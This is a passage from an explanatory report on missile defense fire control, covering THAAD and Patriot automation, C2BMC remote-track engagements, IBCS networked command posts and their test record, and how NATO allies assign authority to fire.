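2. The software matches the missiles to the places they threaten.
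3. It calculates the first, last and best opportunities to shoot, and chooses launchers so that the intercepts do not overload the radar.
4. It sets the launch time. The interceptor launches once the predicted meeting point is accurate enough for the kill vehicle to correct the remaining error.
5. After the intercept, the radar assesses the result. If the interceptor clearly missed and there is time, the system fires again immediately. If the result is unclear, it identifies the target again and starts a new evaluation.

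The software chooses launchers again at fixed intervals and whenever something important changes, so it may carry out a different plan from the one on the screen.

The chapter does not mention a person approving a shot at any point in this sequence, though that may reflect its technical focus more than actual practice. Since "engage hold" applies to THAAD as well as Patriot, THAAD must have an automatic mode, and its crew can veto individual engagements. The crew also approves the settings beforehand and, under delegated authority, presumably decides when to allow automatic fire. Whether crews normally approve each intercept is not public.

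If Patriot or THAAD is to fire a second interceptor after a miss without waiting for the crew, the original approval has to cover both shots. Waiting for a new approval would delay the second shot, possibly until it was too late to intercept the missile. Commanders who want a person to reconsider between shots therefore lose some of the benefit of being able to fire again.

In March 2026, the Missile Defense Agency's website still described the fire control component as the part that plans and executes intercepts. DOT&E reported in fiscal 2018 that the program had urgently released two software builds, 2.8.2 and 2.8.3, and still had long-standing shortcomings in training and documentation. The training finding matters more here than the builds, which are now outdated, because a crew whose main power is to veto needs to understand why the software chose a particular plan.

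### Dividing targets with Patriot

THAAD covers the altitudes above Patriot's reach, according to a soldier in the U.S. Army's *Fort Sill trains THAAD batteries*. THAAD normally gets the first chance to intercept a missile that comes in high enough, and Patriot can engage any that get through. Some short-range missiles may never climb high enough for THAAD, so Patriot must engage them alone, as it must aircraft and cruise missiles.

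THAAD also covers a much larger area than Patriot. In 1997 the U.S. Army recommended placing Patriot batteries within 20 kilometers of the sites they defended against ballistic missiles. A town 60 kilometers from the nearest Patriot battery might be protected only by THAAD.

Suppose eight missiles arrive, five bound for an airfield defended by both THAAD and Patriot and three for a town defended only by THAAD. Each interceptor works 70 percent of the time, failures are independent, and there is no time to see the result of one THAAD shot before firing another. If THAAD fires two interceptors at every missile, it uses 16. If it fires two at each missile bound for the town and one at each bound for the airfield, it uses 11. On average, 1.5 of the missiles bound for the airfield then reach Patriot, which fires one interceptor at each. The airfield has the same protection either way, and the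 second approach saves five THAAD interceptors for the next attack.

Layered defense with THAAD and Patriot works only if each crew knows what the other is doing. Patriot has to be ready for the missiles that THAAD misses and must not waste interceptors on those THAAD has destroyed. Debris from a high intercept falls into Patriot's coverage, and a battery in automatic mode might fire at a large piece if the software misclassified it as a warhead. Air defense artillery fire control officers (ADAFCOs) coordinate the two layers.

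The Army can also put both layers under one crew. According to the Missile Defense Agency, a THAAD battery can include launchers for the MSE, the newest version of Patriot's PAC-3 interceptor, which gives it more chances to engage and conserves THAAD interceptors. One fire control system could then select a high or low shot. Firing the MSE would bring a THAAD crew closer to the problem Patriot crews faced in 2003, because friendly aircraft fly at those lower altitudes and a false track could again send a seeker toward one of them.

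## C2BMC and firing on another sensor's data

Patriot and THAAD crews mostly fire at missiles that their own radars are tracking. With data from C2BMC, the network that links American missile defenses, a crew can also fire at a missile that its own radar has not yet found or will never find. The crew then relies on a distant radar that another service may operate under another commander.

### What C2BMC does

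One of C2BMC's main jobs is to combine tracks from several sensors. A radar measures distance much more precisely than direction. For example, at 1,000 kilometers, an error of 0.03 degrees puts the target about 500 meters to one side, while the distance may be right to within ten meters. A second radar that sees the missile from the side can precisely measure the sideways position that the first measures poorly, so together they can locate the missile far better than either could alone. The software must also work out whether two tracks show one object or two. If the recorded position or orientation of one radar is slightly wrong, a single warhead can appear twice.

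C2BMC also directs the forward-based AN/TPY-2 radars and the Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska. A sensor manager at a regional headquarters can use it to order a radar to search a strip of sky or to look where another sensor has found something. DOT&E reported that in fiscal 2015 a manager could task one radar by hand or let the software task up to two. If the automated equipment failed, a backup could manage only one radar.

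By 2015, C2BMC had more than 70 workstations for planning and display at the major commands and supporting headquarters. Its planning tool could estimate how well a given arrangement of ships, batteries and radars would perform, but not in real time.

### What it does not do

C2BMC does not choose which unit should fire. Each weapon system has its own fire control, and in 2015 DOT&E found that C2BMC could not coordinate engagement decisions at the system level. If two ships and a THAAD battery could all reach the same missile, C2BMC could send the track to all of them and show headquarters what they were doing. People still had to decide which unit would fire, either through a standing plan or over voice and data links.

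The Missile Defense Agency was already working on this in fiscal 2011, when DOT&E reported that a future software version, Spiral 8.2, was meant to assess engagements and recommend what to do. The agency fielded a form of that version between December 2018 and June 2019. But DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) still lists "interoperability and maturation of engagement coordination" among the missile defense system's five biggest challenges, as the previous year's report did. The new report does not repeat the unqualified finding of 2015, so C2BMC may now offer some help. In April 2026 Collins described force-level engagement coordination as still in development, as part of a separate project to connect the services' fire control networks. The first component of that project is due in 2027–2028.

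The network's overall performance is also hard to measure. The agency stopped funding a simulation of the entire system in fiscal 2024, and DOT&E says nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without one. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the agency had not completed its planned flight, ground and cyber tests in fiscal 2022, according to Airforce Technology. Shephard Media's *US Missile Defense Agency told to step up its communication game* describes an earlier GAO report that called for telling military users more about what the system can and cannot do. Neither finding is specific to C2BMC, but a crew firing on remote data especially needs to know the network's limits.

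### The data a ship needs

A ship needs more than a dot on a shared display to aim an interceptor. It needs the following data, most of which appear in *ASNE BMD Panel* (Anderson, 2011), a briefing by the technical director of the Navy's Aegis missile defense program.

| Data | What they contain | What the ship uses them for |
|---|---|---|
| State vector | Position and velocity at a stated moment, six numbers in all | Predicting the missile's path |
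| Track quality | A single grade for the track's accuracy | A first check on whether the track is usable |
| Covariance | How uncertain each of the six numbers is, and how their errors are related | Judging whether the kill vehicle could find and reach the target |
| Classification and discrimination | What kind of object this is, and which object in the cluster is probably the warhead | Choosing what to hit |

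In Anderson's sequence, the ship first receives the state vector and track quality. It predicts where the missile came from and where it will land, then requests the covariance.

### Launch-on-remote and engage-on-remote

In launch-on-remote, the ship fires on another sensor's track, and its own radar takes over later. In engage-on-remote, the ship relies on other sensors' data until the kill vehicle's own sensor takes over. The table compares the two methods. Its information on engage-on-remote comes from Anderson's briefing. Its information on launch-on-remote comes from the *Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense FTM-15 Fact Sheet* (2011), which describes the plan for the first of the four tests below.

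| Step | Launch-on-remote | Engage-on-remote |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A forward radar tracks the missile, and C2BMC reports the track over Link 16, a military data link | A forward radar or another ship sends the track |
| Firing solution | The ship calculates an intercept and points its own radar to where the target should appear | The ship calculates an intercept and a recommended launch time |
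| Launch | The crew launches on the remote track | The ship launches on the remote track |
| Early flight | The ship guides the interceptor with remote data while its radar keeps looking for the target | The ship guides the interceptor with remote data |
| Later flight | The radar finds the target, the software matches its tracks to the remote ones, and guidance switches to the ship's own track | Guidance stays on remote data |
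| Final approach | The kill vehicle uses its own sensor | The kill vehicle uses its own sensor |

The ship's radar must track the interceptor and send it updates in both modes, but in engage-on-remote it does not have to detect the target.

Remote data can make an otherwise impossible shot possible. Suppose the latest useful intercept comes 420 seconds after the attacking missile lifts off and the interceptor needs 150 seconds to get there. The ship must then launch by 270 seconds. If its own radar has a firm track only at 300 seconds, that is 30 seconds too late. If a forward radar has one at 120 seconds, the crew has 150 seconds to decide. The ship can then launch on the forward radar's track and have its own radar take over in flight, which is called launch-on-remote. If the ship's radar would not detect the missile before 420 seconds, only engage-on-remote would work.

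A failed data link does less harm in launch-on-remote, because the ship may still find the target with its own sensors. In engage-on-remote, the interceptor has only a prediction of the target's position, which gets less accurate every second.

### When a track is good enough

According to Anderson, the software recommends when to fire based on an "EOR FOM", presumably an engage-on-remote figure of merit that scores how likely the remote data are to support an intercept. He gives no minimum score, and the real threshold is probably secret. As with any SM-3 shot, the track must bring the target into the kill vehicle's view and within its reach.

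The uncertainty in the target's position grows between updates. If the position error is σₓ, the velocity error is σᵥ and the two are unrelated, then after *t* seconds without an update the position error is roughly:

*σ(t) = √(σₓ² + (σᵥ × t)²)*

Suppose σₓ is 500 meters, σᵥ is five meters per second, and the kill vehicle can correct an error of up to two kilometers. Suppose also that the designers want 3σ to fit within that limit, which would cover about 99.7 percent of cases in any one direction.

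| Seconds since the last update | Three times the position error | Good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 km | Yes |
| 60 | 1.7 km | Yes |
| 88 | 2.0 km | Just |
| 100 | 2.1 km | No |

The same radar measurement can therefore be good enough or too old, depending on when the kill vehicle needs it. A ship that launches two minutes before the intercept relies partly on updates that have not arrived yet. For engage-on-remote, passing the threshold at launch means the shot should work if the distant radar and its link to the ship keep working.

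The test is also reliable only if the covariance is accurate. If a sensor reports an error of 500 meters when the real error is 1,500, the track will pass and the interceptor may well miss. Even a track with a small covariance may be following an object other than the warhead.

### The tests

Remote firing predates the four main tests below, all of which ended in a hit. In February 2008 the Navy shot down a failing American satellite with an SM-3 launched using data from land-based sensors. The FTM-15 fact sheet lists this event as a forerunner.

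| Test | Who fired | Whose data | Target | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTM-15, April 2011 | The destroyer USS O'Kane | An AN/TPY-2 radar on Wake Island | Intermediate-range missile | Launch-on-remote |
| FTM-20, February 2013 | A cruiser | Two experimental tracking satellites | Medium-range missile | Launch-on-remote |
| FTI-03, December 2018 | Aegis Ashore | Infrared satellites and an AN/TPY-2 | Intermediate-range missile | Engage-on-remote |
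| FTM-44, November 2020 | The destroyer USS John Finn | Sensors linked through C2BMC | Missile representing an ICBM | Engage-on-remote |

FTM-15 had the most realistic setup of the tests described in public accounts. The target flew from Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands, and no participant knew when it would launch. The radar followed a search plan based on simulated intelligence. A C2BMC suite at Pacific Command's headquarters in Hawaii matched the radar's track to the launch and forwarded the track to the ship. The interceptor hit the target, but its third-stage motor behaved abnormally, and the program later redesigned a part.

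In FTM-20, the target's warhead did not separate from its booster, so the kill vehicle did not have to pick it out from a group of objects. DOT&E notes that this was the first intercept by a ship with the newer Aegis 4.0 software whose fire control was "set up with remote engagements authorized". Remote firing is therefore a setting that people enable, and a ship can have a good remote track but be unable to fire on it because nobody has done so.

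FTI-03 went further because the interceptor flew on C2BMC's combined track. According to Lockheed Martin (2019), which makes both C2BMC and Aegis, the Aegis radar never detected the target. DOT&E independently describes the test as an engage-on-remote intercept. In FTM-44, C2BMC supplied discrimination data as well as the track, according to *Mission Success*, a Lockheed Martin release reprinted by ASDNews. Discrimination data matters against an ICBM because the warhead is likely to fly among other objects.

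The four hits cannot be used to estimate a success rate, because the table lists only selected tests and each had one target. DOT&E says flight tests have been limited in raid size and in scenarios where several systems engage together. Large raids and joint engagements would put the most strain on a shared radar.

More recent tests have used remote data mainly for simulated shots. In June 2025 the Long Range Discrimination Radar tracked a target resembling an ICBM, and C2BMC passed the data to Ground-based Midcourse Defense for a simulated intercept. In the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *A Discussion On Missile Defense Transcript* (2025), Timothy McRae of the Missile Defense Agency described another test, probably FTX-40 in March 2025. A prototype satellite tracked a hypersonic vehicle, C2BMC passed the data to an Aegis ship, and the ship simulated an engagement. DOT&E lists live Aegis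 intercepts in 2024 and 2025 but does not describe any of them as remote.

Collins made the strongest recent claim when he credited C2BMC with remote engagements in combat in the Middle East, but he gave no number of shots or hits and did not say which mode the crews used. The testing office confirms only that C2BMC relayed threat information between systems in "stressing scenarios" during real events. Crews have probably used remote firing in combat, but the public record does not show how well it works against large attacks.

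Hypersonic gliders will make remote data more important, because a ship's radar detects them so late. The agency is adapting Aegis to use such data with an interceptor being developed to hit gliders. Much of the data would have to come from satellites. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has overestimated the readiness of some critical parts of its planned missile-tracking constellation and may not get the capability as quickly as it expects.

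### Who may fire

In FTM-15, sensor managers from the 94th Army Air and Missile Defense Command controlled the radar. C2BMC received the radar's tracks, selected some and forwarded them to the ship, where a Navy crew launched the interceptor.

The sensor managers had no power to order or forbid the launch. Supplying a track does not give anyone engagement authority, which stays with the firing unit's own chain of command. A ship's captain needs the same permission to fire on remote data as to fire on data from the ship's own radar.

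Remote data can widen the set of targets that an existing order allows a ship to engage. Suppose a theater commander authorized a ship to engage "any ballistic missile the ship can intercept" over a certain sea when the ship could see only missiles bound for one allied port. A software update then gives the ship remote tracks of missiles bound for a neighboring country, some of which it can now hit. The order's wording allows the captain to engage them, but the commander never considered that case. Permissions should name the places to defend, and commanders should review them when the network changes.

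The crew also has fewer ways to check a remote track. It can see whether the track is still updating and whether the predicted impact point makes sense, but it cannot use the ship's radar to see an object below the horizon. A likely error is choosing the wrong object. If C2BMC forwarded the track of a fuel tank and left out the warhead, the crew could not tell from the ship's radar that anything was missing.

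Sharing one track among several systems also weakens layered defense. If an Aegis ship and a THAAD battery both fire on the same combined track, an error in it can make both miss. A THAAD battery that checks the remote track against its own radar before firing is less exposed to such an error, but it gives up part of the extra range that remote data provides.

### Who answers for a bad track

The published rules on engagement authority make the person who orders the shot responsible for it. Inquiries also looked first at the shooter after the Gettysburg fired on American jets and after the Patriot shootdown of April 2003.

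The Gettysburg investigators judged the captain by the information he had. By that standard, a captain who fired on a remote track that met the software's threshold would probably not be blamed. The sensor manager might not be blamed either, having pointed the radar as planned. The mistake could lie in how C2BMC matched two tracks, or in a radar that understated its error, and in either case no single person would have made the decision that went wrong. Investigators would need a record of what each sensor sent and what the software did with it. The track could also be a deliberate fake. DOT&E still ranks cyberattack among the top five challenges and says that nobody has rigorously tested the whole system against it in realistic conditions.

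Responsibility would be clearer if one officer had to certify each remote source before a crew could use it, and could withdraw the certification during a battle. The Navy's setting that authorizes remote engagements could serve this purpose if someone in the sensor's chain of command helps decide when to turn it on.

### One radar and two commanders

Under American joint doctrine, when commands cooperate, a supported commander leads the mission and sets priorities for the help that supporting commanders provide. The supporting commanders largely decide how to provide it. When commands cooperate across regional boundaries, the supported commander is normally the one whose region is under attack.

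Suppose a missile from Iran is heading for Romania, and Aegis Ashore launches an interceptor at it using data from a radar in the Middle East. European Command is the supported commander, and Central Command, which runs the radar, supports it. A minute later, a second missile rises toward an American base in the Persian Gulf. Central Command is the supported commander for that missile while still supporting the defense against the first. The rule determines who leads the defense against each missile, but not which missile the radar should track if it cannot track both well enough.

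The sensor manager, or software the manager has set up, will make that choice in seconds. In the earlier example, the interceptor bound for the first missile could tolerate an 88-second gap in the radar's updates, so the radar could turn away for a minute without harm, but turning away for the last 100 seconds would make the interceptor miss. The manager could therefore waste an interceptor that another command has already launched, perhaps without realizing it. C2BMC's display of engagements in progress should help, but only if the manager has time to look at it.

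Someone above both commanders has to set the order of priority before an attack. Homeland defense already comes first when it competes with a regional defense for the same radar. The Secretary of Defense could settle a dispute between two regions, but not within a missile's flight time. The simplest rule would be for a radar to keep supporting any interceptor already in flight until the kill vehicle no longer needs it, though the radar might then pick up the second missile late.

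European and Central Command have practiced this kind of sharing for years. In 2015 the agency tested data exchange between them, including search patterns that their radars would carry out jointly, and DOT&E reported that C2BMC generally worked as intended. More radars would make conflicts rarer, and Collins said the agency had studied placing another AN/TPY-2 in Eastern Europe. But demand for the radars is also growing. In June 2025 the agency tested whether the Long Range Discrimination Radar could track objects in orbit for U.S. Space Command while continuing to watch for missiles, which adds another command to those using that radar.

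## IBCS: one command post for many sensors and launchers

C2BMC passes tracks between weapon systems that each keep their own fire control. IBCS, which is replacing the Patriot command posts, puts the Army's fire control on a network. A crew at one command post can launch one battery's interceptor using data from another battery's radar. The person who approves the shot may sit many kilometers from both the launcher and the radar and belong to neither battery.

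### What replaces the Patriot shelter

A Patriot battery's radar normally feeds only its own engagement control station, which commands only its own launchers. If the radar breaks down, the launchers have little targeting data, even if a neighboring radar is tracking the same missile.

DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, an article in the testing office's fiscal 2023 report, describes the equipment that opens up this set:

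- Engagement operations centers hold the software and the workstations.
- The Integrated Fire Control Network carries the data, and mobile radio relays extend it to distant radars and launchers.
- Interface kits are adapters that connect each radar or launcher to the network, through either a center or a relay.

With IBCS, batteries and battalions use the same kind of command center, while Patriot has a different shelter for each. IBCS replaces seven older command systems, according to the manufacturer's account in Intelligence Community News' *Northrop Grumman and U.S. Army Demonstrate integrated battle command system at Pentagon*.

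The Army eventually wants IBCS to replace THAAD's command post and the headquarters of air defense brigades, among others, according to the trade publisher Tactical Defense Media. In March 2026 DOT&E described a smaller network of Patriot radars and launchers and Sentinel radars, which search for aircraft, drones and cruise missiles. The Army had also used software updates to integrate two newer systems. The Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS) is the successor to the Patriot radar, and the Indirect Fire Protection Capability (IFPC) is a launcher for shorter-range interceptors.

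### One target, from two partial tracks to an intercept

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a cruise missile is flying toward an airfield at 250 meters per second. A Sentinel radar off to one side detects it 40 kilometers from the airfield, 160 seconds before impact. The Patriot radar at the airfield first detects it 60 seconds later, at 25 kilometers. Ten seconds after that, a ridge hides the missile from the Sentinel.

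1. The Sentinel's measurements travel through its interface kit to the network, and the software starts a track.
2. From 60 to 70 seconds both radars see the missile. The software has to recognize that they are following one object, and it combines their measurements into one track.
3. The Sentinel loses the missile, but the track continues on the Patriot radar's data. The crew does not have to identify a new object halfway through the engagement.
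4. The software works out which launchers can reach the missile, and recommends a launcher and an interceptor type.
5. An operator checks the identification and orders the shot.
6. The command travels over the network to the launcher. The interceptor receives updates on the target's position until its own seeker takes over.

The main gain from IBCS is more time to decide. If the last useful intercept comes at 150 seconds and the interceptor flies for 30 seconds, it must launch by 120 seconds. A crew that has only the Patriot radar and gets a firm track at 65 seconds has 55 seconds to decide. If the crew gets a firm Sentinel track at 10 seconds, it has 110 seconds.

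The ten seconds of overlap also help the software keep a single track of the missile. If the ridge had hidden the missile from the Sentinel at 50 seconds, the software would have had to predict its path for ten seconds. If the missile had turned during that gap, it might have reappeared as a second, unidentified track.

### What the software chooses and what the crew approves

| Decision | Part played by the software | Part played by the crew |
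|---|---|---|
| Which radars to use | Combines the available measurements | Can direct the radars |
| What the object is | Labels the track | Checks or corrects the label |
| Which launcher and interceptor to use | Recommends a pairing | Accepts it or looks for another |
| Whether to fire | Prepares the engagement, and may carry it out if commanders allow automatic fire | Orders the shot, or supervises |
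| Which route the data take | Reroutes around failed relays | None in normal operation |

The third row differs most from Patriot. According to *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires* (Williams, 2026), IBCS determines the most effective weapon against each threat and saves advanced interceptors for the hardest targets. (Williams is the technical director of the Army's IBCS project office, not the retired admiral who wrote about Aegis.) A Patriot officer mostly decides whether to fire an interceptor from the battery's own stock, while an IBCS officer may see a recommendation to use a cheaper missile from another unit. That recommendation would be based on someone's earlier judgment of what an advanced interceptor is worth.

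Public accounts differ on who gives the order. In a test that Warrior Maven describes, citing a Northrop Grumman essay, soldiers tracked two imitation cruise missiles. One was jamming radars, so the soldiers had to identify the other as the threat before launching a PAC-3 at it. According to the U.S. Army's *Army successfully demonstrates LTAMDS 360-degree capability*, IBCS "determined an engagement solution" and commanded the intercept in a later test. Both accounts could be true if a soldier approved the solution before the software sent the command, but neither specifies the firing mode. Williams writes that the network can pass data for either automated engagement or a quick human decision. IBCS can therefore put a person in the loop or on it, as Patriot's modes do.

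### Fewer crews and wider mistakes

A Patriot battalion with four batteries needs four battery crews and a fifth to supervise them. With IBCS, the Army can still put a command post at each battery, or it can let one command post control several batteries. The command posts also connect to a tent with more workstations, so the number of seats in a truck no longer limits the crew.

The number of people deciding matters most in a large attack. Suppose 12 missiles arrive together and the crews have 30 seconds. Four officers who divide the missiles evenly have 10 seconds for each, while one officer responsible for all 12 has 2.5 seconds for each. A center can split the tracks among several operators, but doing so reduces staffing by less than the Army might hope.

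Merging command posts can also remove the battalion's check on its batteries. If one center both conducts and supervises engagements, someone there must stick to supervising.

| What goes wrong | Patriot battery | Several batteries on IBCS |
|---|---|---|
| A radar fails | The battery's launchers normally lose their target data | Another radar may keep the track going |
| The command post fails | One battery stops fighting | Another center may take over, but until it does, every battery under the failed center waits |
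| A relay fails | The battery can still fight with its own radar and launchers | A radar or launcher drops out unless the data have another route |
| The software mislabels a track | One battery may fire by mistake | Every center that shares the picture may see the wrong label |
| The crew enters a wrong setting | One battery follows it | Every launcher under that center follows it |

Losing a relay matters more when fire control depends on it. If a message must pass through three relays and each works 90 percent of the time, it gets through 73 percent of the time. A second, independent route of the same length raises that to 93 percent. A jammer that covers both routes, or a software fault that all the relays share, removes the benefit.

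Combining radars can suppress a false track or spread it. The phantom missile in the Patriot shootdown of April 2003 came from interference between radars. With IBCS, a second radar covering the same area might have shown no missile, giving the crew a reason to doubt the track. But if the software accepts a track from one radar alone, the phantom appears on every center's screen and any battery may fire at it.

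### What the operational tests found

The first large test with soldiers ran from March to May 2016 and went badly. The Army went ahead despite DOT&E's concerns that the system was immature. Workstations froze during missions, and a typical repair took about 13 minutes, longer than most missile attacks last. Screens often showed several false tracks when only one aircraft was flying. When a relay failed, operators could no longer use the radar or launcher behind it.

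DOT&E estimated that the system had a 6 percent chance of running for 72 hours without a failure serious enough to abort the mission, against a requirement of 90 percent. If failures occur at a constant rate, 6 percent corresponds to one about every 26 hours on average, and 90 percent to one about every 680 hours.

Soldiers also could not coordinate effectively with the authorities who identify targets and permit engagements. DOT&E blamed immature software and the system's limited ability to work across several levels of command. Link 16, the data link to other services, did not work effectively and produced duplicate tracks. So although the Army could hit targets in the flight tests, it lacked a working process for getting permission to engage. It put the production decision on hold that August.

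The second test, from July to September 2020, went much better. The force had two battery centers and one battalion center, according to Defense.info's *An Update on IBCS* (2020). In one engagement, soldiers destroyed two imitation cruise missiles with one PAC-3 each, using Patriot and Sentinel radar data while jamming had taken down a relay, according to Breaking Defense's *IBCS* (2020). A relay failure had cut off equipment in 2016, so this result is good evidence that the network had improved, though it covers the loss of only one relay.

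In its early analysis, DOT&E found better reliability, but pandemic travel limits had kept its staff from watching the test. It also reported that the air picture differed between centers in some events, which could lead crews to duplicate shots or miss targets. Faults in the tools that simulated Patriot radars and launchers made the system's effectiveness hard to judge.

In January 2022 the Army split the main operational test of IBCS in two because of known software faults. The first half exposed more faults, according to DOT&E, and developers changed the software before the second half. DOT&E used only data from the second half to judge how well IBCS defended against integrated attacks. The Pentagon approved full production in April 2023, after a classified DOT&E report. At that point the Army could issue IBCS only to a test battalion in the United States, under a conditional release.

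According to DOT&E, the Army ran a further campaign in November 2023 almost entirely in simulation, with four simulated Patriot launchers. DOT&E judged it inadequate for assessing effectiveness because the simulation of the new LTAMDS radar was unaccredited. Faulty simulations also delayed the next full operational test, which began in June 2025. On October 2, 2025, soldiers intercepted two maneuvering cruise missiles in a contested environment, according to the Army's account, *IBCS coordinates cruise missile intercepts in key follow-on operational test* (Sherman, 2025).

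The flight tests are good evidence that the network can connect a radar to a launcher, but weak evidence of how it would perform against a raid of dozens of missiles, which the Army can afford to rehearse only in simulation. Repeated problems with the simulators therefore weaken the case for IBCS in large raids, where the Army most needs it.

### Fielding in the Army, Poland and Guam

The U.S. Army has ordered IBCS in quantity but has been slower to issue it to ordinary units. It awarded a $145 million full-production contract for fiscal 2024, according to Defense Mirror's *Northrop Grumman Delivers First Production Integrated Battle Command System to U.S. Army*. In March 2026, DOT&E expected the operational test to finish by the end of the month. The results are to inform the release of IBCS to operational Patriot battalions and a separate decision by the Army's chief of staff on whether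 to send it to Europe and the Indo-Pacific.

The Army sent IFPC prototypes to South Korea in fiscal 2025. An IFPC platoon has four launchers, a Sentinel radar and one IBCS center, according to DOT&E's *Indirect Fire Protection Capability Increment 2 (IFPC Inc 2)*. In IFPC's 2024 trial, communications between the launchers and the center often failed during simulated missions. Williams wrote in April 2026 that IBCS was already having strategic effects in "key theaters", but he did not name the units or say what they had done.

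Poland ordered IBCS with its first Patriot batteries in 2018, five years before the Pentagon approved full production, and has since received those batteries. It had never operated Patriot, so its crews had no habits from the older command post to unlearn, but they also don't have that post to fall back on. Poland plans to connect shorter-range launchers as well, which would put very different interceptors under the same kind of command post.

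Guam is to have several defense systems. The Army's share includes IFPC and two specially configured LTAMDS radar prototypes, due in fiscal year 2027. In its latest annual report, DOT&E called the radar "not currently suitable" because it broke down too often and took too long to set up and pack. The Army did not plan to test the Guam prototypes for cybersecurity first.

Guam also has an Aegis system with its own fire control, so the island's defenders will have to divide targets between IBCS and Aegis, as ships and THAAD batteries already do elsewhere. In December 2024 the Aegis system shot down a medium-range target with an SM-3, the first such intercept from the island, according to DOT&E.

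### Can any sensor serve the best shooter?

The Army's slogan for IBCS is "any sensor, best weapon". The best evidence for it is a flight test on July 15, 2021, in which, according to the Department of Defense, IBCS engaged an imitation cruise missile with help from Air Force and Marine Corps sensors. Warrior Maven, probably describing the same test, reports that the sensors included two F-35 fighters and a Marine radar.

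"Any sensor" means any sensor that the Army has connected and whose data is good enough for the interceptor being used. A PAC-3 has its own radar seeker, so other sensors only have to guide it close to the target. The older PAC-2 family relies on the Patriot radar to illuminate the target near the end of the flight, so a Sentinel radar cannot replace the Patriot radar for the whole engagement. A transmitter must also be positioned to send updates to the interceptor.

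Delay and misalignment limit the choice further. A cruise missile flying at 250 meters per second moves 500 meters in two seconds, and a ballistic missile at two kilometers per second moves four kilometers. Software can correct for a known delay by predicting the target's path, but the prediction is less accurate if the target maneuvers. A misaligned radar puts the target in the wrong place, as can happen on C2BMC. The shots of August 2020, July 2021 and October 2025 were all at cruise missiles or imitations of them, so they provide little evidence about pairing unfamiliar sensors with launchers against much faster ballistic missiles.

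New equipment also has to be tested together. The Army planned to test the newest Sentinel radar in early 2026, at the same time as the main launcher it is meant to support. DOT&E objected that the two tests would not be connected. Both could succeed without showing that the radar can guide that launcher's interceptors.

### When the best launcher belongs to someone else

The software can recommend a launcher that the officer has no authority to use. Suppose one battery has permission to engage missiles bound for a port, and a neighboring battery has orders to save its interceptors for an airfield. A missile heads for the port, and the software finds that the neighbor's launcher has the better shot. The first battery's officer may engage that missile but has no permission to use the neighbor's interceptors. With two separate Patriot shelters, this problem would hardly arise, because the officer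 could not launch the neighbor's interceptors.

Asking for permission to use a neighbor's launcher can reduce the chance of stopping a missile, even when the neighbor has the better shot. Suppose the officer's own launcher has a 50 percent chance of success and the neighbor's has 80 percent, but asking takes so long that the officer can no longer fire the first launcher. If the answer is always yes and arrives in time 60 percent of the time, the chance of stopping the missile is 0.6 × 80 = 48 percent. Asking is the better choice only if the answer arrives in time more than 62.5 percent of the time.

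Commanders can avoid the delay by giving authority to the center fighting the target and letting it use a fixed number of interceptors from each neighbor. They could instead set the software to recommend only launchers the crew is already authorized to use. That is simpler, but the crew might take a poor shot without learning that a better one existed.

The 2016 test failed on coordination with these authorities, so it is one of the results that matter most for the slogan. DOT&E's later public articles give no specifics on whether the Army has fixed the problem, and the detailed findings are classified.

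### Automation since 2025

The Army now delivers IBCS software in increments and submits a new testing plan each year. An update can change which weapon the software recommends, so crews may need retraining even when their screens look the same. In his 2026 article, Williams describes automation that combines tracks, chooses weapons and reroutes data, but he does not mention artificial intelligence or machine learning.

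He also describes a prototype that extends this automation to offensive strikes. When a sensor detects an enemy launch, the network calculates where the missile came from and where it is going. It then sends the data to long-range artillery and air defenses for automated engagement or a rapid human decision.

An error is more dangerous in counterfire than in interception. If the track is false, an interceptor usually flies into empty sky, while a rocket fired back at the supposed launch point lands on the ground, perhaps among people who launched nothing. The launch point can also be wrong when the missile is real, since a radar that first detects it in mid-flight has to calculate backward. Permission to intercept a missile should therefore not include permission to fire at its apparent launch point, even if one network can do both.

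## Engagement authority in NATO, Japan and other alliances

An American officer who wants a neighboring American battery to fire can appeal to their shared commander. But allied crews may answer to different governments, whose laws differ on when their forces may shoot. A ballistic missile can arrive within ten minutes, so the governments have to decide in advance who can authorize firing.

### How NATO agrees its rules

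All 32 NATO members sit on the North Atlantic Council, which decides by consensus. The Council sets the rules of engagement for any mission under NATO command, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (2025). The Supreme Allied Commander Europe, always an American officer, then carries out the military part of the mission.

The North Atlantic Council could not debate whether to intercept a missile already in flight. If each ambassador spoke for one minute, the meeting would last more than half an hour, while a missile fired from 1,500 kilometers away takes about ten minutes to land.

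NATO allies announced the first version of a missile defense for European territory at their Chicago summit in May 2012. NATO (2012) noted in a fact sheet that engagements might last minutes or even seconds, and that the allies had already agreed on the rules for operating the system. Ivo Daalder, then the American ambassador to NATO, said that the allies had tested the command procedures and put the Supreme Allied Commander in charge of the mission. *NATO summit brings BMD details into focus* (2012) reported that a launch order would not need a plenary session.

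Each government can therefore veto the rules while the Council is writing them, but it does not vote on engagements once a missile is in the air. Consensus also makes the rules hard to change, because one government can block a revision that the others want.

Under the Supreme Allied Commander, Allied Air Command at Ramstein in Germany is responsible for the mission. A few weeks before the summit, that headquarters ran simulated engagements using Patriot batteries in Germany and the Netherlands and the American destroyer The Sullivans in the Mediterranean, according to NATO (2012). The alliance's current policy, which defense ministers endorsed in February 2025, combines "centralised control" with "decentralised execution" (NATO (2025)). Headquarters sets the direction and allocates resources, and tactical units have flexibility to respond. The rules on how far down the authority to fire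 is delegated are confidential.

### What stays national

Under the 2025 policy, members permanently assign their national authority for air and missile defense to NATO, in peacetime and war. RFE/RL reports, however, that each country ultimately decides how to police and defend its own airspace. These can both be true because NATO runs a standing defense with the forces members have contributed, while a government can still command the forces it has kept, such as a Patriot battery not placed under NATO command, over its own territory. NATO describes the interceptors, sensors and bases for ballistic missile defense as voluntary national contributions.

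Governments can use their own judgment more with aircraft than with ballistic missiles. In September 2025, after Russian fighters entered Estonian airspace, NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte said that decisions to fire on an intruding aircraft depend on its intent, its weapons and the risk it poses. He added that the Supreme Allied Commander had the "overall prerogative", according to European Pravda's *Rutte outlines whether NATO will shoot down Russian intruding aircraft* (2025). NATO pilots can warn an aircraft by radio or escort it away before anyone considers shooting. Neither works on a warhead, so the rules for ballistic missiles have to depend mainly on where the missile is going.

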